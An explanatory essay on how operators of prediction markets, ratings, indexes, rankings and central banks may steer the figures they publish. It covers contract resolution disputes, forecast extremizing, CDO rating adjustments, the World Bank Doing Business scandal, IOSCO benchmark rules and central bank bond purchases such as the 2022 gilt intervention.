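In 2025, Polymarket ran a market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. People traded more than $200 million on the question, and the outcome depended on what counted as a suit. Ukraine's president had worn military-style clothing since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Under the rules, "a consensus of credible reporting" would decide whether he had worn one. In late June, Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit.

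Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to the holders of a digital token called UMA. Anyone can propose a ruling by putting up a deposit, and the ruling stands if nobody challenges it within a short period. If people keep challenging it, the token holders vote in secret, and those who have committed more tokens get more votes. The system rewards voters who sided with the majority and fines those who didn't.

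The token holders ruled that Zelensky had not worn a suit. Polymarket had also posted that there was no consensus in credible reporting that he had.

The voting system pays voters to agree with each other. This works well when the answer is obvious, because everyone expects the others to vote for it. It works less well when voters must decide whether a jacket is a suit and people disagree. Each voter then has to guess how the others will vote, and a note from the exchange is an obvious guide, so an operator could steer the vote without holding any tokens.

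The fines may also be too small to keep voters honest. Suppose a voter holds $1 million of tokens and would lose 0.1% of them, or $1,000, if she ended up in the minority. She also owns 100,000 NO contracts, which will pay $100,000 if NO wins and nothing otherwise. Even if she is sure that the right answer is YES, she can expect to gain by voting NO if her vote has more than about a 1% chance of changing the result. Secret voting stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't remove this conflict of interest.

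### Who gains from the ruling

An exchange that rules on its own contracts has no direct stake if customers are only betting against each other, but its ruling still moves a lot of money between them. On each April contract, Kalshi's decision to pay 29 cents was worth 71 cents to the NO holder, who would have received nothing if death had counted as YES. Kalshi's group would have shared in that gain if its affiliated market maker held NO contracts. The exchange also has to think about future business, and may not want to upset the thousands of small customers who bought YES, or the few trading firms that sold it to them and supply most of the exchange's quotes.

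A token vote moves the ruling from the exchange to token holders, who may have bets of their own. Token holders also share an interest in keeping traders' trust, because their tokens would lose value without it. That may restrain a large holder in a small market, but much less so when the holder's bets are worth more than the value the tokens would lose.

On Manifold, the person who writes a question usually decides how it resolves, and may also bet on it. This takes little effort, and she knows better than anyone what she meant. But she could rule in favour of her own bet and risk only her reputation. That risk might be acceptable for a question among friends about whether someone will finish a marathon, but not for a contract that newspapers quote.

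A named outside source is usually the best choice if a suitable one exists. In 2010 the CFTC approved contracts on a film's opening-weekend takings, partly because an independent company collected the figures and had its own reasons to keep them accurate. The exchange's rules barred trading by studio employees who helped compile the data. The contracts never traded, because a month later Congress banned betting on box-office receipts.

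The people who control an outside source may also be tempted to manipulate it, though. If the stadium contract settles on the council's published minutes, the clerk who writes them could buy YES and then choose the word "approved". The minutes might also be ambiguous, for example if they say "approved as amended". But anyone can read the minutes and check whether the exchange followed them, which isn't possible when a committee decides what is fair.

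### The case for and against late clarification

The argument for clarifying a contract after trading has begun is that nobody can foresee every outcome. If most traders understood "approve" to include conditional approval, ruling that way gives them the bet they thought they had made and gives readers the forecast they thought they were reading. Sticking to the literal words can reward the few people who spotted a drafting mistake, at the expense of everyone who read the question the normal way.

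The counterargument is that the rules were the contract, and some traders had read them. A careful trader who knew about the death exception might have bought NO on Khamenei's March 1 contract for 98 cents. If Kalshi had given in and paid YES, she would have lost all of it because other people hadn't read the terms. Traders would also learn to bet on which side will complain more loudly.

Late clarifications are also a problem because the operator already knows the price and may know who holds which positions. An operator with a preference could wait to see which reading suited it. Vague contracts leave more room for this, so an operator that wanted to steer the outcome would have a reason to write them.

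The two arguments are strongest in different cases. If the terms don't mention conditional approval, the exchange has to decide how to treat it, and what traders understood is a sensible guide. But when the terms already cover the case, as Kalshi's terms covered death, a notice that changes the answer takes money from one side and gives it to the other. A notice about conditional approval does less harm a month before the vote than on the night itself, because traders who dislike it can still sell, though only at the new price.

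An exchange that has written a misleading contract could also bear the cost of its mistake. To honour both readings of the April contract, Kalshi would have had to pay each YES holder $1 and each NO holder 71 cents. A YES and a NO contract together normally pay $1, so this would have cost the exchange 71 cents per pair. That would be expensive, but it would make exchanges more careful about their titles, and they would gain nothing by favouring one side. Kalshi's refunds applied the same idea at a much lower cost.

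The remaining option is to void the contract. Whether this is neutral depends on what voiding means. Suppose Ben sells a YES contract to Ann for 40 cents, and she sells it to Cara for 65. The council then approves the stadium with conditions.

| | Exchange cancels every trade | Exchange pays a last traded price of 62.5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | breaks even | gains 25 cents |
| Ben | breaks even | loses 22.5 cents |
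| Cara | breaks even | loses 2.5 cents |

Cancelling every trade means taking back Ann's 25-cent profit, which she may have withdrawn weeks ago. Paying the last price lets her keep it, but then traders' payouts depend on which moment the exchange picks as "last". In Khamenei's case, Kalshi had to choose a minute on a day when prices were moving fast. Cancelling the trades also deletes a forecast from the operator's record, much as dropping a faulty question changes the score on an AI test, so an operator that cancelled markets it had forecast badly would look more accurate than it was.

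### What the CFTC has asked and proposed

In its March 2026 notice, the CFTC asked the public what rules exchanges should have for deciding outcomes and handling disputes about whether an event has happened. It also asked whether credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults, offer a useful precedent. In that market, a committee of banks and investment firms votes on whether there has been a default. If the committee can't reach a large majority, outside experts decide. The committee's members understand the contracts well, but like UMA's voters, they may hold positions that depend on the answer.

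CFTC staff issued an advisory in the same month. The law firm Lowenstein (2026) explains that exchanges must identify their data sources and assess each one's reliability and objectivity. The staff said that relying on a "consensus" of sources the exchange hasn't yet chosen may not be enough. The suit contract used similar wording, although Polymarket's offshore exchange is outside the CFTC's rules.

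In June the CFTC proposed a fuller set of factors for judging whether a contract is against the public interest. *Game Plan or Game Changer* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, lists ambiguous settlement among them, along with the quality of an exchange's data feeds and its procedures for resolving disputes. But this review would apply only to contracts involving certain activities, such as war, assassination, gaming or breaking the law. It wouldn't cover a badly worded contract about a stadium vote, though the exchange would still have its general duty to enforce its contract terms.

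The proposal would have affected contracts on Khamenei leaving office. The CFTC considers a contract on whether a foreign leader will be out of office by a certain date to involve assassination, because killing the leader would settle it. Such contracts are "highly likely" to be against the public interest. Katten explains that an exchange could avoid the problem by limiting the contract to other ways of leaving, such as resignation, electoral defeat or natural death.

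The exchange would still have to decide what happens if somebody kills the leader. If the contract resolved to NO, anyone holding NO would profit from the killing. Paying the last traded price, as Kalshi did, mostly avoids this, because the death doesn't add to the value of either side's contracts. An assassin could still make money by buying YES early and then, once rumours of an attack spread, selling it to people who had read only the contract's title.

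## Can results be corrected without being steered?

Suppose a forecasting platform's users give the stadium an average chance of 70%, and the platform publishes 89%. No user may have forecast 89%, but the platform may still have a good reason for the change, because averages of many people's probabilities tend to be too close to 50%.

### Correction by formula

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, trace part of the problem to the fact that the probability scale ends at 0% and 100%. Suppose the best possible forecast is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. One forecaster gets it right, another gives odds 4.5 times too low (67%), and a third gives odds 4.5 times too high (98%). The two errors are the same size in odds, but the average of the three forecasts is 85%, because there is more room for error below 90% than above it. The median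 is still 90%, so a platform that publishes medians avoids this distortion.

But medians can also be too close to 50%, because forecasters sensibly hold back when they know they are missing information. Suppose the chance starts at 50%, and two forecasters find separate pieces of evidence that each move it to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds, get 49 to 9, and forecast 84%. With three separate pieces, the right forecast would be 93%. Each forecaster is right to say 70% given what she knows, but the median stays at 70% because it doesn't combine their evidence. If they had all read the same newspaper article, 70% would be correct.

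Pushing the average away from 50% is called extremizing. Baron and colleagues use this formula, where *p* is the average and *a* is a number the platform chooses:

corrected forecast = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

With *a* = 2.5 and *p* = 0.7, the numerator is 0.410 and the denominator is 0.410 + 0.049, which gives 89%. An average of 60% becomes 73%, 90% becomes 99.6%, and 50% doesn't change. In log-odds, the formula multiplies the forecast by *a*, so combining two forecasters with separate evidence requires *a* = 2, and combining three requires *a* = 3. If *a* is 1, the formula leaves forecasts unchanged, and if *a* is below 1, it pulls them towards 50%.

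To choose *a*, a platform can find the value that would have given the smallest error on questions that have already resolved. Baron and colleagues did this for 80 two-option questions from the first year of a forecasting tournament with 1,973 participants. One question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For each question, they separated people who rated themselves as more expert from the rest. The errors below are Brier scores, a form of squared error, so lower is better. The last column shows what each value of *a* does to a forecast of 70%.

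| Forecasts combined | Best *a* | Error before | Error after | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 | 82% |
| Experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 | 89% |
| Others, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 | 88% |
| Others, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 | 93% |

The experts needed less correction, presumably because they thought they were missing less. The "after" column makes the method look somewhat better than it is, since it uses the same questions that determined *a*. Still, leaving out one question at a time hardly changed the best value of *a*.

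Even here, someone had to choose which questions to include. Baron and colleagues left out one that seemed misleading, where the average had been on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing makes such a forecast worse, so leaving the question out favours a higher *a*. They disclosed the omission in a footnote, and it probably made little difference. An operator that dropped ten such questions without disclosing it could justify a much stronger correction.

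The formula fails when future questions stop resembling those used to fit it. If the platform starts showing users each other's forecasts, or they all begin to rely on the same poll, they have less separate information to combine. If events with an average forecast of 70% now happen 70% of the time, publishing 89% raises the expected squared error from 0.21 to 0.25. Training can also make the formula fail, because a platform that teaches its users to be bolder and keeps the old *a* corrects their excessive caution twice. Baron and colleagues found some cases in later research where the best *a* was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already much too extreme.

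Another weakness is that the formula treats 50% as the natural starting point. Suppose councils approve only 20% of stadium proposals, and two forecasters with separate evidence each raise their estimate to 40%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would say 64%. The formula with *a* = 2 gives 31%, because it lowers any forecast under 50%. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends moving forecasts away from the base rate, which is 20% here. The method tested there made the average forecast less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data.

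Statisticians have also objected to the whole approach of extremizing an average. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), by Satopää and colleagues, argues that it starts with an average that doesn't fit how people form forecasts, then makes an ad hoc correction. The correction gives "little insight beyond the amount of extremizing itself", so it is hard to know how to improve it or when to stop using it.

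None of these failures is steering, because the formula treats YES and NO alike. If it turns 70% into 89%, it turns 30% into 11%. Some researchers use a version with a second setting that raises or lowers every probability. They can have an honest reason, such as correcting for people who overestimate how often dramatic events happen. But this version can favour YES, so it needs more evidence to justify it.

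An operator can steer a result most easily through the choice of *a*. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, lists this freedom as one reason to be sceptical of the method. An operator who has already seen that the stadium is at 70% could pick any value from the table, publish a figure between 82% and 93%, and cite a respectable study to support it.

A platform can reduce the temptation to steer results by keeping the raw and corrected numbers separate. For several years, the forecasting site Metaculus calculated both a median of its users' recent forecasts and a "Metaculus Prediction", which weighted and recalibrated those forecasts according to users' track records. Anyone who could see both could tell how much the correction had changed the forecast.

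### Correction by judgement

Formulas can't handle every case. If a hundred fake accounts forecast 99% on the stadium one night, somebody has to decide whether to remove them. A person can consider facts that a formula leaves out, but she may also know which result would please her employer. Credit ratings are a good place to look for the effect of that incentive, because a major rating agency had a formula and often departed from it.

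Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other debts into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and sold them in slices. The top slice had first claim on incoming payments, so it was the safest and could earn the highest rating, AAA. A credit rating agency used a model to calculate how large the AAA slice could be. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the model's results with the agency's decisions for 916 CDOs.

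In a draft of the study, Griffin and Tang (2009) report that 84% of the agency's adjustments made the AAA slice larger, and that the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points. For the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model, the agency raised the average share from 42.6% to 69.4%. For the top fifth, where about 85% of each CDO was AAA, the average adjustment was almost zero.

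An honest analyst might often have overruled the model, for example because a CDO had an experienced manager or good insurance, but Griffin and Tang found that such features didn't explain the adjustments. An analyst who distrusted unusual results might also have moved low figures closer to the normal level. She should then have moved high figures down as well, and there is no sign of this in the top fifth.

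The CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades by July 2009, whereas we would expect fewer if the analysts had known something reassuring. The agency was also lenient in applying its own standards. Before April 2007, more than 90% of its AAA slices met only its standard for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimate that without both kinds of leniency, the average AAA slice would have been rated BBB, a much lower grade, and been worth 20.1% less.

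This shows bad judgement but doesn't prove that money caused it. Comparing people with different incentives helps to test that. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares two departments of a single agency. The one that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored them afterwards. Changes in the CDOs' contents, long gaps between the two departments' reports and the market's collapse in 2007 didn't explain the difference.

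Competition probably made things worse, because a bank that disliked a proposed rating could pay a small fee and go to another agency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

The agencies denied wrongdoing. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008, before these studies appeared, that there was "no evidence of any misconduct by our analysts" and that virtually nobody had anticipated the crisis. He wasn't replying to Griffin and Tang, who say only that their data came from one of the three major agencies. They accept that an official examination of more than two million emails turned up little beyond a few embarrassing ones. But Sharma's point about the crisis explains only why CDOs in general did badly, not why the agency they studied had been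 most generous to the ones that did worst.

The evidence is weaker for the S&P 500, the best-known index of large US companies. S&P publishes criteria for joining, such as size, profits and how often the shares trade, but a committee of its employees chooses the members. S&P also sells credit ratings, so a company might hope that buying one would help it get in. In *Is Stock Index Membership for Sale?*, Li, Liu and Wei (2021) used 773 additions between 1980 and 2018 to test whether it does.

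They first measured how much freedom the committee has. The published criteria explained only about 3% of the variation in which companies joined the S&P 500 in a given quarter, compared with 75% for a rival index, the Russell 1000. About a third of the companies that joined from 2015 to 2018 seemed to break at least one criterion. The 3% is weaker evidence of misconduct than it seems, because even an honest committee would look unpredictable when choosing among many qualified companies. In each of those years, more than 100 companies met every criterion and didn't get in, while only about 23 joined.

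More seriously, a recent S&P rating purchase was associated with roughly double the chance that a company outside the index would join in any quarter, adding 0.16 percentage points to a 0.16% chance. The estimate accounted for the company's size, the other published criteria and whether it had bought a rating from either S&P or its competitor Moody's. The association was especially strong for companies ranked 301st to 500th by size, which were near the borderline.

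Li and colleagues also found signs that companies bought ratings to get into the index. When two members announced a merger, which would create a vacancy, large companies outside the index bought more ratings from S&P, and this increase was about twice as large as the increase in their purchases from Moody's. In 2002, S&P made foreign companies ineligible for the index. Their purchases of S&P ratings then fell by 46% to 78% relative to those of US companies, depending on the method, while their purchases from Moody's did not change significantly.

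S&P rejected the study's interpretation. Axios' *S&P denies allegations it sells index inclusion* (2021) quotes the company's statement that its index and ratings businesses are separate and operate independently. David Blitzer, who led the index committee for much of the period, said he wasn't allowed to talk to the ratings staff without a lawyer in the room and wouldn't have known whether a company had hired S&P to rate its bonds. The researchers found the ratings in commercial databases, which weakens this defence.

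Another defence is that companies may buy a rating when they think they are close to joining. Buyers would then be more likely to join even if the committee ignored ratings. Stronger evidence that companies time their purchases this way makes it harder to conclude from their success that the purchases worked. Axios points out that companies may believe a rating helps whether or not it does.

The study appeared in *Management Science* in March 2026 as *Credit Rating Purchases and S&P 500 Index Membership Decisions*. Its main conclusion is the same as the draft's, but its figures apparently differ. In *Can companies buy their way into the S&P 500?* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026), Wei writes that the criteria explain at most 15% of additions. He puts the chance of joining at 15.5% for companies in general and 21.4% for recent buyers of an S&P rating. These can't be quarterly chances for all listed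 companies, and they imply a relative increase of 38%, compared with 100% in the draft. The draft also found that companies added by discretion did worse afterwards than those the criteria predicted, but Wei now says only that they did no better.

In the World Bank's case, investigators could examine what happened inside the bank. Its annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy it was to run a company there, and governments cared about the result. According to The Economist's *How World Bank leaders put pressure on staff to alter a global index*, China's prime minister had a team of perhaps 40 people working on the country's ranking, then 78th. China's reforms improved its score, but many came too late to count in the edition due in late 2017, and China was about to fall to 85th.

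When the edition came out, China was 78th again. The World Bank (2020) later announced that it had received reports of irregular changes to the data in that edition and another. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and reported in 2021 that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly complained to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and other managers. According to press accounts collected in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, the bank then explored adding Hong Kong's data to China's. After that failed, its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, "became directly involved", and staff changed China's figures for starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes.

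WilmerHale concluded, Madhyamam reports, that Kim's office had pressured staff to change the method, most likely at his direction. It also concluded that Georgieva and an adviser, Simeon Djankov, had pressed for specific changes to China's data. At the time, the bank wanted China's support for a large capital increase. Georgieva, who by 2021 was head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. The IMF's board reviewed the matter that October and kept her in the job. The World Bank, meanwhile, ended *Doing Business*, the Press Herald reported.

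Changes like these can be hard to condemn one at a time. Suppose a ranking involves ten judgement calls, each with two defensible answers that put China one place apart. Someone who makes the calls without looking at the ranking will, on average, place China midway between its highest and lowest possible positions. Always picking the answer that favours China would put it five places higher, even though each decision is defensible. The sign of steering is that the person saw the ranking first and then looked for reasons to change it.

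### What an honest correction looks like

Applying the same correction to every case makes this kind of search much harder. An operator who wants the stadium forecast at 93% could raise *a* from 2 to 3, but this would also change every other forecast on the platform and usually make the platform's record worse. The three changes to China's data at the World Bank had no such side effects. A new method applied to every country would also have moved China's rivals, perhaps above China.

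The operator should also set the correction before it knows the results. For a forecast, this means choosing *a* before anyone submits a forecast on the question, not just before the council votes, because the operator may care more about next week's headline than about being right. A cut-off date for reforms serves the same purpose in a ranking. China's late reforms would have counted a year later without an exception.

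Finally, the operator should keep and publish the uncorrected figure. Griffin and Tang could measure the rating agency's generosity only because they had the model's output for each CDO. Li and colleagues had no list of the companies that S&P's criteria alone would have selected, so they had to reconstruct one, and much of the dispute over their results is about whether they did so properly. With enough pairs of raw and corrected figures, outsiders can test whether an operator's discretionary corrections are biased in one direction.

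These conditions can prevent useful corrections. Suppose the stadium's developer goes bankrupt overnight, and the platform's users haven't noticed. The formula still gives 89%, but an employee who reads the news could make a much better forecast. The platform could let her publish 15% under her own name, next to the users' 70% and the formula's 89%. Readers would get her information without mistaking it for the users' forecast, and after a few hundred questions they could see whether her changes had helped.

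### The rules written after LIBOR

Financial regulators have had to decide how much judgement to allow in numbers that many contracts depend on. The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an average of the interest rates at which big banks said they could borrow from each other. Some of those banks held contracts whose value depended on LIBOR, so they had a reason to report false rates. Between June 2012 and February 2013, US and British regulators fined three banks more than $2.6 billion in total over LIBOR and similar rates.

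The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, responded with 19 recommendations in its *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013). They allow "expert judgment", defined as discretion in the use of data, such as estimating today's price from yesterday's trades or giving a firm offer more weight than a completed trade. A benchmark must be based on a real market with genuine trades, and judgement normally ranks last as evidence, but the operator may change that order if its published method allows it. This is sensible for thin markets. On the day somebody paid 70 cents for a stadium contract in a $32 purchase, the standing bids and offers were better evidence than the last trade.

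Operators should publish their method, including their guidelines for using judgement and the steps they take to apply them consistently. With each new figure, they should briefly explain how far they used judgement and on what basis. IOSCO added this requirement after consulting on a draft. Because some respondents worried about the burden, operators may use standard descriptions, but they can't simply repeat that the method permits judgement. They should also record each use of judgement, each departure from normal procedure and the people involved, and keep these records for five years.

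Other principles deal with the operator's stake in the number. Staff who help produce it shouldn't be paid according to how high or low it is. If the operator's owner or another part of its business has a conflict of interest, the operator should disclose it and set up independent oversight that includes users of the number. Leaderboards that take money from the AI companies they rank have a similar conflict.

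An operator that wants to change its method should say exactly what will change, why and when, give users time to comment, and publish a summary of the comments with its reply. Suppose a platform decides that *a* = 2.5 is too strong and switches to 2 while the stadium question is open. The published forecast falls from 89% to 84%, although no user has changed her mind. With notice, readers would know why it fell. The platform could also use the new value only for questions that open after the change.

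IOSCO's principles have large gaps. They are recommendations, and most of IOSCO's members didn't regulate benchmark operators when the principles were written. An operator can apply them less strictly to a small benchmark if it explains why. The duty to explain each figure is lighter for an index built on prices from regulated exchanges, where regularly publishing the method is enough. That makes sense for the share prices in the S&P 500, which anyone can check, but the disputed judgement in that index is which companies to include.

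The principles also exclude statistics that national authorities produce for public policy, such as inflation figures. They do not cover the price of a single bond either, even when a central bank is buying the bond and reading its price as a forecast.

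## What happens when a central bank moves the prices it reads?

If an ordinary US government bond yields 4.0% and an inflation-linked bond of the same length yields 1.8% on top of inflation, the two pay the same when inflation averages 2.2%. This 2.2-point gap in yields is called breakeven inflation. In *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, Bernanke (2004) explained why central banks watch it. Investors may know things about future inflation that the Fed's staff don't, and the Fed also wants to know whether people still trust it to keep prices stable.

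But if a central bank buys ordinary bonds to make borrowing cheaper and their yield falls to 3.7%, breakeven inflation drops to 1.9%, even though nobody has changed their mind about inflation. The figure the bank's economists read then partly reflects the bank's own purchases.

The gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked bonds was already hard to read as a measure of expected inflation. Investors want extra yield on ordinary bonds for the risk that inflation will be high, which widens the gap. The research Bernanke cited put this extra at 0.35 to 1 percentage point. Inflation-linked bonds are harder to sell, so investors want extra yield on them too, which narrows the gap. Both distortions change over time.

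Like the operator of a prediction market, a central bank knows more than anyone about its own next move, and it can outspend any trader. But the two have different purposes. A prediction market's main product is its price, while a central bank is responsible for controlling inflation and often for supporting jobs or financial stability. Lower bond yields encourage people to borrow and build, so moving the yield is how the policy works. This is why EU law exempts monetary policy from its ban on market manipulation.

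Asking how much information a central bank destroys by steering bond prices is more useful than accusing it of steering them, because the bank is one of the main users of that information.

### A forecast that always equals the target

*Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) studies a central bank that uses private inflation forecasts to set policy. A simplified version of the model shows the problem with this approach.

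Suppose the bank's target is 2%, and inflation will be 5% if it does nothing. Private forecasters know this but the bank doesn't. For every point by which their forecast exceeds 2%, the bank tightens policy enough to lower inflation by *k* points. The forecasters allow for this response, so their forecast *F* satisfies

*F* = 5 − *k*(*F* − 2), which gives *F* = 2 + 3/(1 + *k*)

| Strength of the bank's response (*k*) | Private forecast | Change in inflation if the bank misreads the forecast by 0.1 points |
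|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00% | none |
| 1 | 3.50% | 0.1 points |
| 2 | 3.00% | 0.2 points |
| 9 | 2.30% | 0.9 points |
| 99 | 2.03% | 9.9 points |

At *k* = 1, the bank can work backwards from 3.5% and the strength of its own response to conclude that inflation would otherwise be 5%. At *k* = 99, it would have to distinguish 2.03% from 2.00%, and a small mistake would lead to a large error in its estimate.

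If a central bank responded perfectly to private inflation forecasts, they would stay at exactly 2%, whether inflation was otherwise heading for 5% or 1%. The bank then couldn't tell from the forecasts whether to tighten or loosen, so inflation would miss 2% and the forecasts would be wrong. Bernanke and Woodford showed that strict targeting of private forecasts is typically inconsistent with a rational-expectations equilibrium, in which everyone forecasts as well as their information allows and the forecasts fit what everyone then does. They also found that policies close to strict targeting are likely to behave badly. They concluded that private forecasts may be useful, but a central bank ultimately needs its own model of the economy.

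Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012), in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, distinguish between a price that predicts the future well and one that gives a decision-maker the information she needs. A forecast of 2% that the bank always makes come true would predict perfectly but give the bank none of the information it needs, and checking the forecast's calibration would not reveal this problem.

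Inaccurate prices can help a central bank learn from the market. *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets* (Siemroth, 2018) considers a market where random trading hides part of what informed traders know. The bank can't respond perfectly, so informed traders still have a reason to trade, and the bank can learn something from the price. Siemroth shows that this can solve the problem in a case like Bernanke and Woodford's.

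Central banks rely heavily on their own projections. In *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, Woodford gives the Bank of England and the central banks of Sweden, Norway and New Zealand as the most striking examples. Using their own projections makes central banks less dependent on traders, but these forecasts can also get stuck at the target. In *Inflation Forecast Targeting Revisited*, Conrad, Enders and Müller (2025) found that the European Central Bank's two-year forecasts clustered tightly around its old target of just under 2%. Beyond three quarters ahead, its forecasts were no more informative than a forecast of average inflation.

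A bank that always hit its target would produce forecasts like these, but so would one that couldn't predict inflation two years ahead and assumed it would hit its target. Conrad and colleagues note that other forecasters did about as well. The events of 2021 favour the second explanation, at least for that period. That December, euro-area inflation was nearly 5%, but the European Central Bank still projected that it would settle below 2%. Its president, Christine Lagarde, thought an interest-rate rise in 2022 very unlikely. The bank raised rates in July 2022, when inflation was close to 9%.

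### Traders who bet on the rescue

A share price becomes hard to read when traders expect the government to save the company. If the government rescues any bank whose shares would otherwise be worth less than $50, and a rescue adds $20 to each share, then the shares of a weak bank worth $40 without help will trade at $60. So will those of a sounder bank that is worth $60 and won't need rescuing. A regulator can't tell from the $60 price whether a bank needs rescuing.

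This example follows the argument of *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2008). The regulator needs some information of her own to learn from the price, and the worse that information is, the less she can learn, even if traders know everything. If her inspectors can estimate the unaided value to within $8, she can tell $40 from $60. If they can only estimate it to within $15, an estimate of $50 fits both.

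One of their remedies is a prediction market on whether the regulator will rescue the bank. If a contract that pays $1 if there is a rescue costs 95 cents, the $60 bank is probably the weak one. The regulator would have to treat that price as evidence about the bank, not as advice to rescue it. Bernanke warned in his 2004 speech that a central bank trying to do what traders expect soon ends up in "a hall of mirrors".

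Expected intervention also changes how much people trade on what they know. *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2011) models risk-averse traders who buy in proportion to their expected gain divided by the variance of the outcome. For example, if a trader expects to gain $10 a share, with a standard deviation of $20, the ratio is 10/20², or 0.025.

If the government uses its own accurate inspections to cancel out a fifth of the effect of all good and bad news about the company, the trader's expected gain falls to $8 and the standard deviation to $16. The ratio of expected gain to variance rises to 8/256, or 0.031, because the variance has fallen by more than the expected gain. She therefore trades 25% more, which puts more of her information into the price.

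But if the government relies only on the share price, anyone who can see the price can work out how much help is coming, so the help no longer reduces the trader's remaining risk. The government's use of the price makes it less informative, and the ratio goes back to 0.025.

Bond and Goldstein conclude that the government should commit to relying on the price somewhat less than seems best once the price is known. It shouldn't ignore the price, since an informative price is useless if nobody uses it. They suggest the government could keep this commitment by appointing an official who is overconfident about her own information. Their results hold when the government gives struggling firms moderate help, but reverse when it makes bad news worse, for example by closing weak banks. The government's own inspections can also do harm if they are so inaccurate that they add a lot of risk.

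Bond and Goldstein changed their model before publishing *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (2015), but they still found cases where a government should limit its reliance on prices. Citigroup's rescue was a recent example of how closely officials watch prices. The bank's shares fell from about $14 to under $4 in less than three weeks in November 2008, and the official account of the rescue that followed cited the fall. A government that reacts to prices also gives people who would gain from a rescue a reason to push the price down.

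*China's Model of Managing the Financial System* (Brunnermeier, Sockin and Xiong, 2022) describes a market where some people trade for no good reason. Better-informed investors who must sell soon are reluctant to bet against these traders, because the price might move even further out of line before they sell. Volatility can then explode and the market can break down. A government prevents this by trading against these traders itself, much as China tried to do in summer 2015 by organising a "national team" of institutions to buy shares. In the worst case, however, such intervention leads investors to stop studying the economy.

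But the government makes mistakes too, and they affect prices. An investor may then earn more by guessing what the government will buy next than by studying companies. In the model of Brunnermeier and colleagues, this guessing becomes more attractive when others do it, so all investors may switch to studying the government. Prices then become less volatile but also less informative. This is a theoretical possibility, not a measurement of how Chinese investors spend their time, but we can look for it in real interventions.

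### Thirteen days in the gilt market

On 23 September 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. The yield on 30-year gilts (UK government bonds) rose from below 4% to about 5% within days. Bond prices fall when yields rise, and the drop in gilt prices forced some pension funds to sell gilts.

Many of the funds had bought gilts with borrowed money. For example, a fund might put in £25 million, borrow £75 million and buy £100 million of gilts. If gilt prices fall by 20%, its gilts are worth £80 million and it has £5 million of its own money left. To get back to borrowing £3 for every £1 of its own, it must sell £60 million of gilts. Those sales push prices down further and force other funds to sell.

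On 28 September, the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day until 14 October. It later doubled the daily limit and added inflation-linked gilts. The 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point on the first day. The original limits would have allowed £65 billion of purchases over the 13 trading days, but the Bank bought only £19.3 billion. It limited the prices it would accept, and on 4 October it rejected every offer.

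The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, insisted on the deadline, telling the funds on 11 October that they had "three days left" to sort themselves out. The Bank stopped buying on schedule, began selling the gilts on 29 November and had sold them all by 12 January.

The Bank's purchases dampened the market's reaction to the government's plans, but the Bank never promised a particular yield, so yields could still reflect traders' views of those plans. The 30-year yield climbed back to about 5% on 12 October, while the Bank was still buying. It fell sharply on 17 October, after the Bank had stopped, when a new finance minister cancelled most of the tax cuts.

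### How much information is there in a panic?

Defenders of such interventions can argue that a price set in a panic contains very little information worth protecting. The pension fund in the example sold £60 million of gilts because its lender wanted money back. It would have sold the same amount even if its managers had thought gilts were a bargain.

On this view, calming a panic can make the price more informative, even if the central bank also suppresses some real information. The invented example in the table compares the squares of the two standard deviations to show how much of the variation in a bond yield comes from information.

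| | Swings due to information | Swings due to everything else | Share due to information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panic, bank stays out | 0.10 points | 1.00 points | 1% |
| Panic, bank steps in | 0.05 points | 0.20 points | 6% |
| Calm market, bank stays out | 0.10 points | 0.05 points | 80% |
| Calm market, bank steps in | 0.05 points | 0.11 points | 17% |

In both cases, the bank halves the market's response to information. During the panic, this trade-off is worthwhile because the bank also removes most of the forced selling. In the calm market, there is little forced selling to remove, and traders' guesses about the bank's next move cause new price swings. The argument therefore supports short interventions in panics much better than long ones in ordinary times.

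It also depends on somebody correctly recognising a panic. Researchers at the Bank of England later estimated that forced selling caused at least half of the fall in gilt prices. That strongly supports the Bank's decision, but the tax cuts themselves may also have caused a large fall. A central bank that treated the whole fall as panic would have been protecting the government from investors' opinion of its budget.

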